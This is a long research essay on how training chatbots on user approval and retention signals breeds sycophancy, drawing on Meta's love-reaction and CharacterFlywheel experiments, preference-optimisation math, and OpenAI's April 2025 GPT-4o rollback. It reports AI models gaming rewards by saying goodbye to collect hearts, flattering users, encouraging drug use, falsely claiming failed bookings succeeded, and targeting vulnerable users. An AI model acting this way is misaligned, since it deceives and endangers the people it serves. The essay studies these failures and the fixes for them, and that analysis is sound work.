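By 2025 Meta was using such signals to train a much larger model. Han and colleagues chose hearts over other signals partly because they were linked to retention. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks. This is a published case of a company choosing a reward signal with retention in mind, but the researchers were describing a method, and their account doesn't establish that Meta's managers had set a target.

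They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how strongly each kind of training influenced the model and aren't directly comparable with the 36% above. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

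| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model trained on paid experts' judgements, fell by about 4% and 16%. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

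The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them a wonderful day and said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta had chosen hearts because they were associated with retention, but the model learned from them to end conversations.

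A 28% increase on one heart per 1,000 messages adds only 280 hearts per million messages. If the association with retention were causal, an increase of this size would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, which no A/B test could detect. The association may not be causal, because people who like a chatbot presumably both click on hearts and come back. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the new versions improved retention.

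The experiment did not test for sycophancy, and the fall in helpfulness could have come from misplaced goodbyes as much as from flattery. But it does give direct evidence that a modest weight on users' reactions changes a model's manner within one training run.

The researchers knew that the reward model was weak on safety. Users rarely add a heart to a refusal, so the model gave low scores to justified refusals. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. They also proposed, but had not yet tried, counting hearts only if an answer was already helpful enough. In the short-story example, requiring at least 0.8 on the main reward would rule out the flattering answer, however much weight hearts were given.

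Meta's reward model could also influence which models the company released. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions once real users tried them. Han and colleagues recommended using the reward model, together with checks on safety and factual accuracy, to block releases that would lower users' satisfaction. But this might also block an update meant to correct a model's flattery.

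### CharacterFlywheel

Meta used both routes for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as improving engagement, measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters during a test. Depth is total use per person among people who used them at all, so it can rise when occasional users drop out, though breadth would then fall.

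The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Its main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models to predict several user signals and kept two of these models. One estimated whether the user would continue within ten minutes, and the other estimated whether they would give a thumbs-up.

Nie and colleagues decided not to use these predictions directly as rewards. They found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, and they linked this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. People also give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, not to clarifying questions, which favours long answers over useful questions. Reactions also vary by type of conversation, with romantic role-play getting a different mix from other types, so a reward model could score well by recognising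 the topic and ignoring the quality of the reply.

Existing models wrote several replies to a real user's message, the reward models ranked them, and the next model was trained to imitate the best. User behaviour still influenced training through these rankings, but the next model was under less pressure to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

Meta then tested each version on about 10% of users for a week, against a control group of the same size. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The eleventh version raised engagement breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and the fourteenth raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

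The twelfth version failed in its A/B test, where engagement breadth was flat and engagement depth fell by 2.9%, even though a reward model trained on users' conversations had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Its replies were also full of emojis. The researchers concluded that they had pushed the model too hard towards a score that no longer matched what people wanted, and they now aim to keep the reward model's preference rate below 65%. This is a sensible limit on reward hacking, but it protects engagement. If people liked being flattered and came back for it, the reward model and the A/B test would agree, and the problem would go undetected.

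The team had other safeguards, including safety classifiers, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour before each release, and checks on emojis and stock phrases. Its published response measures omit sycophancy but include positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% of replies to 60%, and preachy tone, which fell from about 25% to under 18%. The researchers present both changes as improvements, and they may well be, but a model that was becoming more sycophantic could produce the same figures.

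The seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.6% on one programming test, compared with 86%. Meta finished that version before the public launch, so live users' clicks probably had little to do with these declines. But characters became much better at staying in role, with violations of their instructions falling from 26.6% to 5.8%.

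Meta used A/B tests to help choose how to train the characters as well as which version to release. The team compared two reinforcement learning algorithms on real users and switched to the one that gave 1.5% more breadth. It also found that training on conversations with the latest model, instead of older models, increased depth by 10.6%. Some of the gains came from changes other than the characters' manner. Letting the characters create pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%.

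### What short tests miss

A week-long test can count visits, but it is too short to detect many kinds of harm. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop speaking to their sister, the test will probably end before they regret it. Even when they do regret it, they may not use the chatbot any less, because they now have one fewer person to talk to.

Short tests also give heavy users too much weight, because they include only people who visit during the test. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test will include about 150 people, two thirds of them heavy users. Doubling the length of a test usually only halves the bias.

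A week-long test still overrepresents heavy users if the others visit rarely enough. Suppose the second group visits on one day in 30. About 21 of the 100 will appear during a seven-day test, so heavy users will make up 83% of the people in it. Now suppose a new model satisfies two more in every 100 heavy users and three fewer in every 100 occasional ones. The test will show satisfaction rising by about 1.1 percentage points, although it has fallen by half a point across all 200 people.

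Wang and colleagues offer a statistical correction, but it assumes that the change being tested doesn't affect how often people visit. A company therefore can't rely on it when testing whether a friendlier model brings people back.

When dissatisfied users leave, the remaining feedback looks better. For example, a company might test a flattering model on 900 users who enjoy flattery and 100 who dislike it. On the first day, the first group gives 45 thumbs-up and 9 thumbs-down, and the second gives 1 and 10, so 71% of the clicks are positive. The 100 then leave. If the others behave as before, 83% of the next day's clicks will be positive, although the model hasn't changed. Retention figures would show the loss if the company kept counting everyone who started the test, but a reward model trained on the second day's clicks would learn nothing from the users who left.

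Novelty can also distort the result, because people who know the old model may use a new one more just to try it out. Chai avoided this in its 30-day test by recruiting only new users, for whom every version was unfamiliar. The advantage of its reward models grew over the month, so short tests can underestimate an effect.

Companies could run longer tests, but these are slow and hard to maintain. Chai had to keep the same people on the same chatbot for 30 days to measure retention once. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that companies often can't keep a control group on an old model for long, because that means maintaining two models and giving users different experiences. OpenAI concluded after April 2025 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. This is hard to put into practice. Han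 and colleagues found that reward models predict hearts well, but warn that retention is much more difficult to predict because it depends so little on any one answer.

### What users notice and raters miss

Despite these faults, a company that ignored its users would probably build a worse chatbot. Paid raters follow guidelines somebody else wrote and judge conversations in which they have no stake. Their preferences aren't very stable either. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on earlier batches of live chats and used them to predict annotators' choices in new batches. The models were right only 50% to 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

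Real conversations also expose failures that no one thought to test for. Meta's characters often answered Hindi messages in English, partly because the reward model scored English answers to those messages higher than Hindi ones. After the team collected examples from live use and retrained, the failure rate on a set of difficult cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. Live use also revealed replies that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and the team reduced these by 58%.

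Complaints may be a more useful training signal than praise. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Chai's users gave the top rating, four stars, to 84% of the messages they rated. A reward model trained to avoid bad replies, by predicting whether a message would get at least three stars, lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to predict four stars had no clear effect.

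A company could send thumbs-down answers to experts and train on their corrections, without rewarding thumbs-up ratings. The experts would still have to read the conversations, because people also give a thumbs-down to correct answers they don't like.

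## Why training on approval produces sycophancy

Preference training can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters, so a company could end up with a sycophantic model even if the people rating its answers only mildly preferred agreement. Experiments support this, but they also suggest that models are already quite sycophantic before they are trained on approval.

### From a slight preference to a habit

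The Bradley–Terry model also works in reverse, turning people's choices into a gap between two scores. If raters choose answer A over answer B with probability P, the gap must be

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose a user states something false, and the model can either agree or correct them. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60 to 40, its reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

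Training then pushes the model towards high rewards. If nothing held it back, the model would end up always giving whichever answer scored highest, so companies usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the standard version, as described by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

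The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the price of drifting. The best possible solution multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each answer by

exp(reward / β)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Say the starting model agrees with the false claim 30% of the time. At β = 0.5, the agreeable answer gains a factor of exp(0.41 / 0.5), or about 2.25, over the correction. The odds go from 30:70 to 67.5:70, so the trained model agrees about 49% of the time. Smaller values of β have a much larger effect:

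| β | Factor gained by the agreeable answer | How often the model agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% |

At β = 0.2, the model corrects the user only 24% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the correction.

### What the simple case leaves out

A real model can write countless agreeable answers and countless corrections, some much better than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens then. Agreement becomes more common if the agreeable answers have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than the corrections. (They define β the other way up, so in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

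When optimisation is weak, whether training increases agreement with the user depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few very high-scoring answers can decide the result. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and nine in ten of those score 0.5 while the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreeable answers average only 0.75, so weak optimisation (β = 5) slightly reduces agreement, from 50% to 49%. Strong optimisation (β = 0.5) instead raises it to 85%. A company that tested a lightly trained version could easily conclude that its reward was safe.

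The risk of sycophancy is also much lower if the starting model rarely agrees with the false claim. If it agreed 1% of the time instead of 30%, training at β = 0.2 would raise that to only 7%.

Even the raters' overall preference isn't enough to predict whether the average reward favours agreement or correction. The reward depends on log-odds, which give lopsided judgements more weight, so strong dislike of the worst flattery can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten but reject it 99 to 1 in the tenth, they choose agreement 54% of the time, yet the average reward favours correction.

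The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Companies have neither, and they combine approval with other rewards, so the percentages in the table aren't forecasts for any actual chatbot.

### What raters prefer

Some of the early evidence about raters comes from an Anthropic paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's preference data in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and then used those features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best, and truthfulness also helped an answer. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56-to-44 preference for agreement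 is weaker than the one in the example above, but at β = 0.2 it would still raise agreement from 30% to 59%.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeable answer. Even on the hardest misconceptions, the agreeable answer scored higher only 45% of the time. Much of the 95% was therefore probably due to a preference for fuller answers. Each agreeable answer was also the best of 4,096 attempts, which made the test severe. Human raters tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

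Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced two forms. These models are very old now, but later work has also found effects in both directions.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made a distinction that earlier work had often missed, which is that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. This team at Meta graded answers in three sets of human preference data, including Anthropic's and votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and checked how often the winning answer was the more agreeable one:

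| Preference data | Winner more agreeable | No difference | Winner less agreeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60–40 split in the example. In the third, which collected judgements from five countries to study differences in values, it won 52% of the time.

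Raters' preference for the more agreeable answer was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. For invalid claims about morals and relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters' taste for flattery evidently varies, and a company can change the preference it records by changing whom it asks and how. Even a preference for deserved agreement could lead to sycophancy if a reward model trained on it learns to favour agreement in general.

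Shapira and colleagues tested whether actual reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The researchers then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

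The reward models thus favoured the truth on most prompts but leaned towards agreement on the rest. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers, increasing the number of answers raised sycophancy on the prompts where the reward leaned towards agreement and lowered it on the others. This is good evidence for the theory, because the scores predicted whether selection would make the model more or less honest on a prompt.

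They also suspect that the lean toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. Someone who believes a false claim will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may know better. If this conjecture is right, clicks from live users are a riskier reward than the judgements of paid raters, since users always rate answers to their own questions. The large lead for agreement in Chatbot Arena is only weak support for the conjecture, because Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, which may differ in much besides how readily they agree.

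### Learning which users to flatter

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a model can learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

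In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model had already been through safety training, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with even the most extreme views of users who asked about politics.

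The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that monitors average behaviour could easily miss this, because even a complete change in how the model treats 2% of users moves an average by at most two percentage points. The model also did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

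The attempted remedies were disappointing. Mixing safety data into the training set, even as 75% of the examples, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead.

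No real users took part in these experiments, and the researchers built settings that rewarded bad answers. They concede that one setting was unrealistic. The experiments are strong evidence about what training does when some users reward harmful answers, but they don't show how many real users would.

### Sycophancy without approval

A company can also make a model more sycophantic without rewarding approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then used supervised fine-tuning, with no raters or reward, to train five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

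The warm models made more mistakes on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. On plain questions, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. It was 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average on plain questions.) But the warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would probably not have noticed the extra mistakes.

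To check whether fine-tuning in general was the cause, the researchers trained some of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported this comparison for two models. The published version added GPT-4o, and the share of conditions in which the cold models did significantly better than the warm ones fell from about 90% to 79%, though the main figures hardly changed.

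Warm and cold answers may differ in other ways too, and Isley and colleagues' results suggest that a kinder tone needn't make a model more sycophantic. But a company that makes its chatbot friendlier to bring people back, and doesn't check for sycophancy, could make it more sycophantic even without training on clicks.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The prompt never mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately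 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values.

The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But the gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, and it was still growing when training stopped.

The same team found a larger effect without any training. They placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message designed to invite agreement. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the messages were meant to be difficult, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller. Still, companies add memory to chatbots partly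 because people like not having to repeat themselves, and that memory could also make the chatbots more sycophantic.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If approval were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply at the preference stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. They used three tests of sycophancy. Here are the average scores for the three models:

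| Stage | Drops a correct answer under pressure | Agrees with the user's opinion | Flatters or validates the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55% | 85% | 78% |
| After preference training | 52% | 89% | 79% |
| Final release | 52% | 93% | 78% |

Most of the increase in flattery came from supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate examples. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and the average change across all nine was close to zero. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2 points during preference training and by another 12 in a later stage that included reinforcement learning on answers that could be checked for correctness.

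This is serious evidence against the simple story, but it doesn't rule out user signals as a cause. The published recipes for these models don't include clicks from a live chatbot, and their preference data may have favoured agreement only slightly, or not at all. Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on the effects of approval indirectly. If the examples come from an assistant already trained on what people like, a model that imitates them will learn that assistant's habits.

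Other experiments have traced the origin of sycophancy to nearly every stage of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that these results differ partly because researchers have treated two behaviours as one. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. In some tests the prompt contained a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B". In others the model answered first and the user then objected.

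Every pretrained model tested deferred to suggestions in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. This is unsurprising, since ordinary text is more likely to continue with the professor's answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports another experiment in which this kind of deference appeared within the first few billion tokens of pretraining, long before a model can hold a conversation.

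When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, however, pretrained models mostly kept it, while every post-trained model gave in more often than the pretrained model it came from. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than a reasonable response to new evidence.

Yang and colleagues' pretrained models, by contrast, often dropped correct answers under pressure. But the study's simulated users offered increasingly elaborate arguments, and a pretrained model, which hasn't been trained to converse, may respond to those quite differently than to "Are you sure?" The two results are compatible if pretraining makes a model suggestible and post-training teaches it to back down. Yao and colleagues' findings don't show which part of post-training is responsible.

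### Training against sycophancy

Preference training can also reduce sycophancy if it uses different preferences. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained models on descriptions of personal conflicts. For each conflict, a frozen copy of the model listed other people whom the advice would affect. If someone asked whether to let an AI write their reviews of other researchers' papers, the list might include the researchers whose papers were under review. The model wrote ten possible answers, and the copy judged whether the user and each of the other people would find each answer acceptable. Training then favoured answers judged acceptable to everyone over answers that at least one person was expected to reject.

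On average across four models, the share of clear verdicts that endorsed a user's plan to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. For general advice requests, the gap between how often models and humans endorsed the user's actions fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Models sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%.

The training algorithm was closely related to direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. This suggests that the choice of preferences matters more than the algorithm. But the main model in the study also criticised more people who had done nothing wrong. The researchers didn't test whether real users liked the new answers or came back, which a company with a retention target would want to know first.

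Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller change, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the raters' preference and keep agreement at 30%. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. However, a company needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims to apply the penalty, and strong optimisation may produce agreeing answers that the detector misses.

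Cleaning the training data may not prevent sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that very few training examples looked sycophantic individually, and that neither filtering the data nor penalising individual answers helped. Penalising the model for relying on an internal pattern of activity associated with sycophancy stopped sycophancy from increasing and preserved the other benefits of preference training.

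Another option is to train without preference labels. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a reward that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question. The reward reduced sycophancy, apparently because it gave higher scores to rarer answers. This makes sense when the sycophantic answer is the common one, but a rare answer can also be wrong. The method also needs considerably more computing power than the alternatives.

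### How slight a lean is enough

Training on signals linked to return visits can make a model more agreeable even if those signals favor agreement only slightly. Suppose a signal favors agreement by 51 to 49, which gives the agreeable answer a reward advantage of 0.04, a tenth of that in the first example. At β = 0.2, training would raise agreement from 30% to 34%, an increase a company might well overlook.

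The rate of agreement could still reach 76% if the developer optimised ten times as hard, with β at 0.02, or repeated the same mild training over ten releases, starting each time from the last model. Each round of mild training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.22, so ten rounds multiply them by 7.4. The repeated training reaches 76% only if the lean towards agreement stays the same and nobody corrects it.

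Outsiders don't know how large the effect is in a live chatbot. Meta didn't test for sycophancy in its experiment with love reactions, and Williams and colleagues used simulated users. A company could cancel a 51-to-49 preference for the sycophantic answer with any other reward that favoured the correction by more than 0.04. That should be easy for arithmetic but much harder for marriage advice.

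## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its aftermath

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company releasing a sycophantic model that its test users had liked. OpenAI published a short explanation in late April and a longer one on 2 May. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published an investigation in the New York Times, based partly on employees who spoke anonymously. The three accounts mostly agree, but they differ on what OpenAI's testers noticed and what its A/B test measured.

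### How OpenAI chose HH

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They wanted a model that was better at science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They narrowed the versions down to the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

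HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a "vibe check". A member of the team told the newspaper that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which they recognised as sycophancy.

In its second statement, OpenAI broadly confirmed this account without naming HH or the team. It wrote that the model's behaviour had felt slightly off to some expert testers, and that it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

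The testers were in a weak position because they had only an impression to weigh against the numbers. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI conceded that its process for reviewing a model's general behaviour was less formal. Neither the company nor the newspaper has named the person who approved the release, and Georgetown Law listed that person's identity among its open questions.

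### Complaints and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started almost immediately. One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat (2025). Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth, Georgetown Law reports.

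Many of these users were testing the model. A Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted describes people baiting it into ridiculous answers, and at least one of the users who described delusions to it was pretending. The screenshots are therefore poor evidence of how often the model behaved like this in ordinary use. But the model had no way to distinguish an invented delusion from a real one, so its answer to someone with a real one might have been just as bad.

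OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Users liked HH in the A/B test but hated it in public, which is slightly puzzling. The loudest users may not have been typical. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said some people had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, especially for brainstorming, according to VentureBeat. Flattery may also become tiresome with repetition, which would fit OpenAI's first statement that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI withdrew the model after complaints, but none of the three accounts reports whether people also used ChatGPT less while HH was running.

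### OpenAI's technical explanation

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The weighted-reward example earlier works the same way.

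OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". In the newspaper's more definite account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams reviewed what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account mentions a copy of HH trained without the new signal, which would be the most convincing evidence. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

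The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law. OpenAI reported that changing the prompt on Sunday night quickly reduced much of the harm. Some of the flattery could therefore have come from the prompt rather than from training. But a new prompt can also suppress a habit that training produced, and OpenAI still thought it necessary to replace the model.

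OpenAI instructed its models in the Model Spec to avoid sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it. HH's good results on those tests were therefore no evidence that it wasn't sycophantic. OpenAI's researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

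### Usage patterns and daily return

The published accounts support different parts of the story:

| Claim | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users in the A/B test liked the update | Yes | Yes, from four employees |
| They came back daily more often | Lists "usage patterns" as a measure but gives no result | Yes, from four employees |
| Testers thought something was wrong | Yes | Yes, from a member of Model Behavior |
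| Staff identified the problem as sycophancy before launch | Not "explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing | Yes, from three employees |
| Investors influenced the decision | Not mentioned | No direct evidence |

OpenAI's and the newspaper's accounts of what staff noticed before launch may be compatible. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a Slack discussion might not count as formal testing. But the company's statement would probably leave readers thinking that testers had only a vague unease about tone, whereas the newspaper's sources said testers had identified the specific problem.

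The difference over usage matters more for the link with investors. "Usage patterns" could mean the number of messages, the length of conversations or how often people return. Daily return is much closer to the numbers OpenAI reports to investors, and a model that improves it will tend to raise daily active users. The employees' claim is plausible because OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Even so, the public evidence that HH won partly because of daily return comes entirely from four unnamed people who spoke to two reporters.

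Neither source shows that investors influenced the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, but nobody they quote connects that pressure with HH. A product team that never considered investors might also have picked the version that users preferred. Internal records could show whether investors influenced the choice. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded in June 2026 that OpenAI hand over its records on sycophancy and user retention.

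### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which its first statement described as having "more balanced behavior". Altman had written on X that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because an even earlier version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. The Journal article in To Vima also reports that the restored model remained sycophantic.

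Users would have had little warning of this. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's description of a 27 March update, almost certainly GG, as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, with clearer answers and fewer emojis. The description doesn't mention a more agreeable manner.

GG is hard to explain by the new thumbs-up reward alone, because OpenAI dates that reward to the April update. Altman and other leaders had also begun receiving strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI may have trained GG on user approval in another way. In its first statement, OpenAI said it generally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to help teach its models, and the Journal's sources said the company had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between side-by-side responses. The April update may have intensified a tendency that the model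 already had.

The rollback therefore removed the version that people were mocking but left many users with a milder form of the problem. The new sycophancy tests also took time. OpenAI had been working on them before April and then sped up the work, but it didn't replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

### GPT-5's cooler manner

OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal. It also added examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily and taught GPT-5 not to do so.

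More than three months after the rollback, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of prompts that could elicit sycophancy, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and a version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users, so GPT-4o was sycophantic three to four times as often as its replacement.

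A model trained against a score will usually do well on tests that resemble it, so the figures from real conversations are more persuasive. They still depend on what OpenAI counted as sycophantic, which its document doesn't define. But a reduction this large suggests that OpenAI could have made GPT-4o less sycophantic once it decided to measure the problem.

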